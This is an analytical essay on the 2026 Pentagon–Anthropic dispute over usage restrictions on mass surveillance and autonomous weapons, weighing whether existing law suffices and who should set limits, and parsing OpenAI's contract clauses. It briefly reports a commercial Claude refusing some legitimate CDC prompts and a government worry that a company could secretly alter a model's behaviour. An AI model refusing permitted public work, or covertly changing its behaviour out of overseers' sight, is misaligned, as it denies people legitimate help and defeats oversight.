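# The argument that existing law and democratic oversight already govern AI surveillance and autonomous weapons

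## The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments that use artificial intelligence for surveillance and in weapons regularly face calls for new limits on both. A common answer is that the constitution, statutes, military regulations and the law of war (the treaty and customary rules on armed conflict) already bind officials whatever tools they use, and that elected institutions oversee those officials. This answer combines two claims. The sufficiency claim is that existing law and oversight already limit AI surveillance and autonomous weapons well enough. The authority claim is that elected government, not a private company, should set those limits. A person can hold one without the other, for instance by thinking that Congress should set the limits but has so far set too few.

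Both claims were at issue in a contract dispute in early 2026 between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic. The Department, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, wanted to use Anthropic's models for anything the law allows. Anthropic agreed but insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government responded by ordering its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and declaring the company a risk to national security.

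### What the military was using, and on what terms

Anthropic's Claude is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. It is a large language model, trained on massive datasets to pick up patterns in language, and with access to software tools it can also carry out tasks without step-by-step direction. The fullest record of its military use is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a family of models for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms.

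One of those companies is the defense contractor Palantir. When Anthropic announced its 2025 award, it wrote that Palantir had integrated Claude into work on classified networks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed the main uses as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, was generating proposed targets in the American campaign against Iran.

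A usage policy is the set of terms in which an AI company prohibits certain uses of its models. A company can back these terms with technical safeguards, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built its two restrictions into Claude as well as its contracts. However, the District Court found that the usage policy was a purely contractual limit on the Department's systems. Claude Gov records risk scores for the prompts it receives, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. Anthropic therefore relied on the Department's promise to follow the two restrictions and had no way to check whether it did.

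The policy for military users was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare remained throughout.

While those bans were in force, the Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and then a contract. On 14 July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's was a two-year "other transaction" agreement to build prototypes. Such agreements fall outside the main federal procurement rules, so the parties must negotiate most of the protections themselves.

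A news outlet's lawsuit led to the release of more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four companies agreed to refine their models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher whom The Intercept interviewed, thinks this casts some doubt on the limits the companies claim to have set. She may be right, but "autonomous systems" can include many systems that don't fire weapons, and the redactions make it hard to tell what the phrase covers in these contracts.

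### From the January memo to the designations

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for offering AI models to its three million civilian and military personnel. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions.

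From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Amodei argued the matter by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Michael was outraged in early December by Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question in which hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them. Michael later declared in court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy.

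The Department's demand became general policy on 9 January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He directed officials to write standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He added that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. The six-page memo does not name Anthropic and mostly concerns speed. Hegseth wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend.

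The emails entered the public court record at the end of June, and Dellinger (2026) published the document in *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*. On 15 January Amodei set out his proposed guardrails in detail. He presented them as based on a supplier's knowledge of how its own models behave and fail, not on a wish to second-guess the military. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling the guardrails "just not workable" and offering "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei was still trying to clear up misunderstandings on 15 February, when he suggested in an email that some of the company's intent had "gotten lost" in the exchange of legal drafts. The opening of that email appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei offered more than once to help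 the Department move to another supplier.

On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting to the court, and nobody disputes her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

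The two sides disagree about how far the Department moved in those three days. The Department told CBS News that it had agreed in principle to both restrictions (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Amodei replied in the same interview that the drafts only appeared to meet his terms, because they contained qualifiers such as "If the Pentagon deems it appropriate". The Department's public position supports his reading, since its spokesman, Sean Parnell, repeated on 26 February that it wanted Claude "for all lawful purposes" (Fortune, 2026).

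Amodei refused that day. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other Claude as indispensable.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no firm doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with the company.

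At ten that night, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was on the phone with Michael settling the last details of OpenAI's own agreement, which Altman then announced. The agreement allowed "any lawful use" and tied its limits to existing law and policy. Critics objected that it could still allow domestic mass surveillance, and within days OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to add wording on the issue, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

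The formal designations bear the date of 3 March and reached Anthropic on 4 March. A supply-chain risk designation lets the Department exclude a supplier from certain procurements on national-security grounds, and Hegseth used two statutes to make it:

- **10 U.S.C. § 3252** covers the Department's national security systems. Congress defined the risk as one that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system.
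- **41 U.S.C. § 4713** belongs to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The notice under it, as Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026) describes it, shut all of the company's covered products out of covered procurements, subcontracts included.

The designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Anthropic's chief executive observed in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the letter under § 3252 applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of a contract with the Department, and did not affect a contractor's other dealings with Anthropic.

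Michael set out the Department's reasons in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its model in the middle of a military operation, and that the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms that would constrain the Department "beyond what is in the law". He also complained that the company had been hostile in the press. Yet on the morning of 4 March, after the designation was signed, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to see why he would still seek a deal with a company he thought might interfere with military operations.

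Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on § 3252 in August, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on § 4713 in September, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### What the two restrictions meant

Neither restriction used a settled legal term. Mass domestic surveillance usually means collecting or analysing information on large numbers of people inside the country without individual suspicion, but the law has no single definition. thezvi makes the same point about "domestic mass surveillance" in *A Tale of Three Contracts* and adds that nobody outside the talks knows how the parties defined it.

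Amodei explained the phrase mostly by example. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable model can combine those records into a picture of any person's life, for very many people at once. Such records are called commercially available information, meaning personal data that anyone, including a government agency, can buy from data brokers. Amodei told CBS News that buying and analysing it in this way "actually isn't illegal" and that it had not been useful before AI.

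The example does not settle how many people surveillance must cover to be "mass", or whether a search for one suspect that runs through everybody's records would count. The wording also shifted. The usage policy protected "Americans", which would include citizens abroad, while Amodei's statement referred to "domestic" surveillance, which would include foreigners living in the United States.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Amodei used a similar definition when he objected to "fully autonomous" weapons, which take people out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He accepted the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine. In the interview he more loosely described the weapons he opposed as ones that fire "without any human involvement". Read strictly, that phrase would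 exempt almost every weapon from his objection, because a person always switches the weapon on.

It is hardest to determine what the ban covers when the system is a language model, which may never be part of the weapon itself. Claude reportedly proposed targets for the Iran campaign in Maven, and this work falls outside the ban if an officer really examines each proposal. It is much less clear how the ban would apply if an officer approves hundreds of proposals in an hour.

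Missile defense is another awkward case, and it may partly explain why the dispute was heated in December. An interceptor that picks and hits its own target is autonomous by the usual definition, but it destroys a missile. Michael refused to treat defense separately, writing that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons.

Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025. According to The Decoder, she thinks that none of the leading AI companies has a coherent policy on military use and that they keep their terms vague on purpose.

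Amodei also gave different reasons for the two restrictions, which matters for the sufficiency claim. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind because the government may lawfully do things with purchased data that Congress and the courts never had to consider. On weapons, he said that today's models are too unreliable to be trusted with the decision to fire, and that nobody had worked out who would answer for a large force of machines under a few people's command. He made no similar legal argument about weapons, and said he might accept them later. A statute that closed the gap in surveillance law would therefore meet his first objection but not his second.

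He conceded much of the authority claim as well. He told CBS News that setting these limits was in the long run "Congress's job", and that a standing quarrel between one company and the Pentagon was no way to settle them. He also said that, to his knowledge, nobody in the military had yet run into either restriction. The dispute was therefore about future uses that the law permits and Anthropic would have barred. If existing law already rules out everything Anthropic feared, there are no such uses, and the two clauses would have added very little to the Department's existing legal limits. If it does not, the clauses would have barred some uses that no statute prohibits.

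Governments outside the United States make the same argument about their own police forces' use of facial recognition and, in United Nations talks, about autonomous weapons.

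## The government's argument and the question of who should decide

American officials made their case against Anthropic in social media posts, interviews and court papers. No single statement contains the whole case, but together the statements form an argument with five premises.

1. Law or regulation already covers the uses that Anthropic feared. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote on 26 February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* reproduced the post. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Department, told Pirate Wires (2026) that the Department itself, the Federal Aviation Administration and other regulators already impose all kinds of restrictions and safety tests.
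2. The Department obeys the law and will put that in writing. Michael asked Anthropic in an email to trust the Department and its "principle of all lawful use cases", a message that the US District Court for the Northern District of California later examined. The Department also told CBS News that it had agreed in principle to both of Anthropic's restrictions.
3. If the rules turn out to be inadequate, Congress, the courts and elected leaders can change them. Officials mostly left this step unspoken. Hegseth came near it when he wrote that the commander-in-chief and "the American people alone" would determine the destiny of the armed forces.
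4. Any limit beyond the law is for elected government to set, and not for a company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Jeremy Lewin, the under secretary for foreign assistance, defended the same principle when OpenAI signed its agreement.
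5. Extra limits endanger operations. Parnell wrote that Anthropic's refusal risked "jeopardizing critical military operations", and Michael's memorandum of 2 March called the company's terms an attempt to gain an "operational veto".

The officials concluded that Anthropic should let the Department use Claude for every lawful purpose.

In his post, Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, but he did not say the same of autonomous weapons. He wrote only that the Department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, and the next secretary may want something else. Michael spoke openly to Pirate Wires about the Pentagon's interest in autonomy, and gave missile defense from orbit as a case where humans are too slow. So for weapons, the first premise can mean only that rules govern them, not that the law forbids them. Amodei denied the premise for surveillance, replying that where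 such surveillance is legal, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI.

The premise about changing the rules deserved more attention than it got. It means the government has to show only that somebody will correct the law's mistakes in reasonable time, rather than that today's law is already right for a technology that changes every few months. Amodei agreed that correcting the law was Congress's job, but he disagreed about the meantime, when he thought AI companies were "the ones who see this technology on the front line".

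That premise is also in some tension with the one about danger. If any limit beyond present law puts soldiers at risk, then a new limit from Congress would too. Officials could answer that a statute is different because officers can learn it beforehand and the government can amend it. That seems a fair answer, but it means they were objecting to limits that someone else controls, not to extra limits as such.

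### Two claims that come apart

The sufficiency claim consists of the premises about existing law, the Department's obedience to it and the power to change it. The authority claim is the premise that elected government should set any further limits. Neither claim implies the other.

Suppose a town council sets a speed limit of 40 miles an hour outside a school. One parent thinks that only the council should set speed limits but that 40 is far too fast, so she accepts the authority claim and rejects the sufficiency claim. Her neighbour thinks 40 is safe. He also sees nothing wrong with a local dealer selling the council only vans that cannot go above 30, since the council can buy vans elsewhere. He accepts the sufficiency claim, but he rejects the authority claim if it means that a seller may never attach a limit of its own.

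Officials often moved from one claim to the other without saying so. Parnell begins his post with what is illegal and ends it by declaring that the Department will not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. His last point may be right, but it is not evidence that surveillance law is adequate. Anthropic's supporters can make the opposite mistake of treating proof of a gap in the law as proof that a company should fill it.

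The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complained that everyone who used to favour government control of AI now opposed it. Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, answered this charge of hypocrisy by saying that people can care about both who decides and what they decide (Wiblin, 2026). Someone may believe that the city should control zoning and still object when the mayor blocks all new housing. Likewise, someone can ask for public oversight of how companies train frontier models without supporting everything a government later demands from those companies.

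### The case for leaving the limits to government

Lewin's version of the authority claim is about who interprets the limits. Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* reports his comment, about an hour after OpenAI announced its agreement, that the contract flowed from "the touchstone of 'all lawful use'". Lewin contrasted limits that refer to existing legal authorities, which the political system has produced, with limits that a private company and its chief executive would interpret. The contrast holds even if two contracts forbid exactly the same acts. Disputes over a limit that a company wrote are about what the company meant, while disputes over a limit taken from a statute are about what Congress meant, and voters can replace Congress.

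Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, argues that even a harmless-sounding contract term such as "you cannot target innocent civilians" gives the supplier a say in deciding who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. Wiblin disagrees with Luckey, but he calls this the strongest version of the charge that Anthropic's position was undemocratic and grants that it identifies a legitimate issue.

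Luckey goes much further than Lewin. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he thinks a defense company that goes beyond what "legislators and elected leaders say" when deciding whom to work with is choosing a "corporatocracy" over democracy. He brought up Google, which left Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analysing drone footage, in 2018 after thousands of employees protested. He warned of a world in which Silicon Valley executives have more power over foreign policy than the president.

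The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington appeal, takes a more moderate position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

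Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who joined a court brief supporting Anthropic, gives perhaps the most persuasive argument for the Department's side. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026), he imagines a future Democratic administration negotiating with Elon Musk for access to Starlink, the satellite internet service. Musk reserves the right to cut the military off if it fights an unjust war, or one that Congress has not authorised. Patel says the term sounds reasonable, but that no military can give a contractor a "kill switch" on technology it has come to rely on. He adds that the vagueness of "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapons" strengthens the Department's case, and that as secretary he would probably have rejected Anthropic's models too. The example is useful because many people who were glad that Amodei drew a line would not want Musk to draw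 one.

There are two claims about who has authority. The strong claim is that a company should not refuse what an elected government lawfully asks of it. The moderate claim is that a company may refuse to sell, but may not sell and then keep a say over how the military uses the product. Luckey holds the strong claim, since he says he will sell to whomever the government tells him he can. Michael's remarks in All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026) fit the moderate one. He says companies that don't want the Department to use their products for its work shouldn't sell to it. Yet Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, which makes sense only if the company was not free to refuse to sell.

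The phrase "elected government" can also refer to different decision-makers. Luckey talks about legislators, but Trump's post gave the decision to himself and his appointees. Neither Hegseth nor Michael holds elected office, though unlike Amodei, they answer to a president who does. Where Congress has passed no rule, "any lawful use" leaves the choice with the Department's own officials. In those cases, the question is whether an appointed official or a company executive should decide.

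### What a seller's refusal decides

Anthropic conceded much of this. Amodei wrote on 26 February that the company "understands that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) opens by conceding that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and calls this a "fundamental prerogative" that the company never challenged. The two sides still disputed whether the government's right to make military decisions includes a right to one company's product on the government's terms.

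It is hard to see how Anthropic's restriction could have worked as a veto, because a veto stops an act and Anthropic could only decline to help with it. A statute against mass surveillance binds every agency it names, whatever tools they use, while Anthropic's restriction bound only the users of Claude. An agency that wanted to do something lawful that Anthropic prohibited could use another model or its own analysts. Hegseth made the same point when he told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI had signed by the end of that week.

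Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Department obey the company's terms of service "instead of our Constitution". But neither restriction would have required anyone to breach the Constitution. The Department could have obeyed both the terms and the Constitution, as it had been doing.

When the Department signs a contract with limits, officials of an elected government have accepted those limits. Reason points out that Anthropic's usage policy had prohibited domestic surveillance since June 2024, more than a year before the July 2025 contract. Michael blames the Biden administration, whose officials he described as "asleep at the wheel" when they signed the first agreements. He has a point about the older terms, which he said ran to 25 pages and barred using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes, a central part of military work. But the Department signed the 2025 contract under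 Trump, and in the later negotiations Anthropic dropped all but the two restrictions. The authority claim gave the Department a good reason not to sign again on those terms, but it does not show that a government loses control to a company by signing.

Wiblin answers Luckey by separating two meanings of "believe in democracy". One is that elected leaders should run the military, and the other is that private citizens and companies should do whatever those leaders ask. He accepts the first but argues that democracy depends on rejecting the second, because it is in states like China and North Korea that people cannot refuse their government's requests. Patel agrees, and rejects the idea that anyone has a duty to help with mass surveillance just because the leader asking for it won an election.

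This is a good answer to the strong authority claim but a weaker one to the moderate claim, because Thayer already allows a company to walk away. Wiblin largely concedes this when he says that the government's wish for suppliers without moral qualms could be a reasonable ground for ending the contract. He objects to the government's decision to then designate the company a supply-chain risk.

He also makes two arguments that do bear on selling with conditions. The first is that a far-sighted defense secretary might welcome a contractual barrier because it could restrain a less scrupulous successor. The second rests on a YouGov/Economist poll, in which Americans who would let AI companies limit what the military does with their products outnumbered those who would let the military use them freely by almost two to one. The poll makes it harder to claim that the restrictions defied the people's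 will, but it doesn't give Anthropic a mandate. A majority that wants limits on the military has a reason to ask Congress for them, and a company that agrees with the majority this year may not next year.

The reply that the Department can buy from another company also depends on the market. Angelo describes Anthropic's partnership with the Pentagon as "once-exclusive", and a sole supplier's refusal can leave a government without a capability for some time. If every leading company adopted the same restriction, the effect would be closer to a rule. Patel doubts this would last, because he expects openly available models to match the best models of a year earlier. A government refused by every company could wait and then use one of those. If he is right, company restrictions are a weak substitute for law, which should somewhat reassure people who worry about corporate power but not people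 who worry about surveillance.

### Whether a supplier's limits endanger operations

Michael fears that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a battle, using a kill switch like the one in Patel's Starlink example. Starlink's owner can turn it off because it is a live service, but Anthropic cannot reach a model that the Department has installed. Before the District Court ruled, government lawyers themselves wrote that such access was "not DoW's true concern".

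The government's lawyers had come to worry that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", so that a new version would follow the company's moral and policy judgments without the Department's knowledge. This concern is harder to dismiss, because nobody can inspect a large model the way an engineer inspects an ordinary program. The court answered that the same is true of every company's models, that the Department and outside cloud providers test each new version, and that the Department controls when to install it. Removing usage restrictions would also not remove the risk, because a company could sign an "any lawful use" clause and still hide something in its model. The court read the lawyers' statement as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the government's measures by accepting the Department's terms.

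Officials could point to two incidents. In one, in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. An over-cautious model can obstruct legitimate public work. But these refusals came from the commercial product, and the monitoring safeguard in Claude Gov cannot intervene in what the model does.

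Michael called the other incident the "trigger point" of the talks. After the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir how the operation had used Claude. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was implying it might pull its software if it disliked the answer, which he found "incredibly scary". Anthropic said this account was false and it had raised nothing with partners beyond routine technical matters. The District Court seems to have considered the same exchange, though it does not name the operation. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive was asking about Claude's performance, the ethics or legality of the use, or something else. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and nobody disputes that Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection.

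Judges have disagreed about how much weight to give these arguments. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority in Washington, described the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). When the same court refused in April to suspend the designation, acting attorney general Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News, 2026).

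The strongest part of the safety argument concerns dependence on suppliers. Models become outdated quickly, and the Department wants each new one soon after its release. A supplier that declines to provide the next version can therefore hurt the military without tampering with the current one. Thayer is right in this respect that a vendor's power to withhold or condition access creates risk "even without an intent to sabotage." The usual remedy is to keep more than one supplier, and the Department was already doing so.

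### The telephone calls

Michael's main evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in live operations is a conversation about a hypothetical missile attack. He told Pirate Wires that he had asked what should happen if a hypersonic barrage were 90 seconds away and no human could respond in time. He said Anthropic's side allowed that this might be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens and you need an ...". Anthropic has called this account "patently false". Michael says 20 people who were in the room could confirm his version.

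The court papers contain other versions. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", but gave no basis for this. In his declaration for the lawsuit on 24 March, he explained that he was referring to the remark about real-time calls for exceptions, which he said was made at the meeting on 4 December. Such calls are much less than a role in the chain of command. The District Court cites only Michael's declaration for what was said at the meeting, and it did not decide whether he remembered it correctly.

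Someone could plausibly have said something like this, since negotiators often improvise when faced with a surprising hypothetical, and "call us" is an easy answer. Having to call the company would be a terrible procedure during a missile attack, and Michael was right to reject it if anyone seriously proposed it. But nothing else in the record suggests that it became Anthropic's position. On 26 February Amodei wrote that the company had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

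Even on Michael's account, the call would have loosened the restriction. Under a flat ban there is no reason to call, because the answer is always no. The supplier has an approval role only when it offers to make exceptions, so a company that tries to be flexible ends up looking as if it wants a veto. The obvious way to avoid this is to write the exceptions down beforehand. Michael says Anthropic did grant one in the talks, for a laser defense against a swarm of drones, and was open to automated missile defense in space.

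### Why refuse a ban on what is already illegal?

If mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and the Department has no interest in it, the Department should lose nothing by accepting a clause against it. Yet it gave up a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite" rather than accept such a clause.

Michael explained to Anthropic that he could not "know every exception for a three-million-person department" or predict the future. This is a serious point, because statutes come with definitions, exceptions and years of court decisions, while a contract that bans "mass surveillance" in a line or two has few of these. An analyst with a lawful task might stop work because a lawyer could not say whether the contract allowed it.

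However, Michael's worry about foreseeing exceptions makes sense only if the clause forbids more than the law does, since otherwise there would be no exceptions to foresee. In that case, some of what Anthropic feared is lawful, and the Department wants to keep it available. Michael accepts this in his memorandum when he complains of terms stricter than the law. Parnell's "which is illegal" can then be true only of a narrower kind of surveillance than Anthropic had in mind. Michael came close to saying so when he objected that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet, and asked why he could not.

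The objection to vendor vetoes is a better answer for the Department, and it is consistent with everything Parnell wrote. An honest tenant can refuse a lease that lets the landlord search the flat for stolen goods, because he doesn't want the landlord to act as the police. Similarly, the Department can hold that mass surveillance is illegal and still refuse to give a company the power to accuse it of breaking the rule and to withdraw its product.

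How far this justifies the refusal depends on what power the clause would have given Anthropic. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, so it could not check them for breaches. If it learned of a breach some other way, it could still have gone to court or refused to renew the contract. Wiblin says that the existing contract did not let Anthropic suddenly cut the military off, and that the government soon accepted from OpenAI the same termination conditions it had supposedly found intolerable in Anthropic's case. He does not quote the two contracts side by side, but if he is right, fear of a sudden withdrawal cannot have been the main reason for the refusal.

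Patel is more suspicious. He argues that no government will ever describe its own program as mass surveillance, and he points to the Snowden leaks of 2013, which showed officials relying on secret interpretations of the law. In his view, a ban that someone outside the government helps to interpret is worth having because officials cannot define it away. This history is a good reason to doubt unsupported assurances, but it is not evidence that the Department was planning a mass surveillance program in 2026.

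Administrative convenience probably also played a part. Hegseth wanted uniform language in every AI contract, and an exception for one company would have led the others to request their own. The agreement with OpenAI avoided that problem by tying its limits to existing law and policy. Such limits add little to the Department's existing obligations, so they protect people only as far as existing law and policy do.

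## What a contract allows when it permits any lawful use

The word "lawful" in a contract refers to rules outside the contract, and the customer writes some of those rules. In American law, higher sources override lower ones when the two conflict, and the lower ones are much easier to change.

### Who can change the law

| Source | Who can change it | How fast | Would the public know? |
|---|---|---|---|
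| Constitution | Congress and three-quarters of the states, by amendment; the Supreme Court, by interpretation | Usually years | Yes |
| Statute | Congress with the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Usually months or years | Yes, apart from classified annexes |
| Executive order | The president alone | A day | Usually, though presidents also issue classified directives |
| Regulation | The agency responsible for it | Often a year or more, with public comment, but there are shortcuts | Yes |
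| Department directive | The secretary or a deputy | A day, if they want to hurry | Often, but the Department can keep a directive secret |

In the fall of 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the civilian government, used one of the shortcuts for regulations. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency issued new terms for AI contracts as a "class deviation" from its own acquisition rules. Contracting officers could use the terms at once, three weeks before they formally took effect. GSA had invited comments on two drafts, but the slow formal rulemaking was still to come.

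Officials can also change what the law permits in practice by reinterpreting it. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, describes 2001 memos in which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel claimed that dragnet surveillance of Americans was legal. Executive officials treated the memos as the law until the government revoked them as unsound.

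Department policy, the lowest source in the table, matters most for weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national-security lawyer, points out that Congress has regulated armed force in general, but only Department policy seems to regulate autonomous weapons specifically. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department can rewrite at any time. It is also doubtful whether a directive counts as "law." An officer who ignores one may face discipline, but a contract that permits "any lawful use" without further terms may well permit what the officer did.

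### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI published parts of its agreement the day after signing it. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract language that follows is narrower than the red lines.

The contract allows the Department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. These conditions probably restrict the Department very little, because it decides what its operations require and writes many of the protocols.

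The next clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This forbids only what existing rules already forbid. If a rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the Department already may not give a model control of that weapon. If no rule requires it, the clause doesn't apply, and the Department may use the model under the permission for all lawful purposes.

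The clause does make a breach of Department policy a breach of contract too, so OpenAI could object to it. But if the Department drops the policy, OpenAI has nothing to object to. The Department might even argue that its current policy doesn't require human control, since Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser phrase.

The ban on high-stakes decisions works the same way, covering only decisions that already need a human's approval "under the same authorities". The contract then cites the directive's requirement for rigorous testing before the Department deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. This is a real obligation to check that a weapon works as intended, but it doesn't require a person to make the decision to fire.

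For intelligence work, the contract requires the Department to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, Executive Order 12333 (the president's general order on intelligence activities) and the Department's own directives, all of which it already had to follow. The contract also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information "as consistent with these authorities". The wording is unclear, and "unconstrained" is a very weak word, because a program that deletes its records after five years is still constrained in some way. Laperruque notes that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), one of the two statutes the contract cites.

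Finally, the contract rules out domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by" the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of soldiers as police, and other applicable law. This again places no limit on the Department beyond existing law.

### The additions of 2 March

Tillipman recounts that employees and users protested, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman admitted the deal was "rushed" and looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI announced two new sentences. One bars the Department, consistent with applicable laws, from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the other, the Department "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of such people, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal information.

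The sentence about purchased data seems to go further than the law does. In remarks that thezvi quotes, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, called it a new and needed restriction if the Department carries it out in good faith, since intelligence agencies are currently free to analyse purchased data on Americans. Carson is a critic of the deal and co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, which makes his concession more telling. The sentence also puts the Department in an odd position, because on the same day Michael objected in his memorandum to Anthropic's terms for going beyond the law.

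Carson then imagined how an "evil" general counsel would escape the new language. In FISA, "surveillance" roughly means intercepting communications, so searching purchased records would not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest ongoing activity, so a single question about who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York would not count as either. The Department also only "understands" the limit to have this meaning, which sounds weaker than a plain prohibition.

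The argument from FISA is the weakest of these. The contract expressly mentions the "use" of commercially acquired information, and judges are reluctant to read a contract in a way that gives some of its words no effect. The argument about single questions is harder to answer, because the published text doesn't define "tracking" or "monitoring". Without those definitions, an analyst could ask a model thousands of separate questions and claim never to have monitored anyone.

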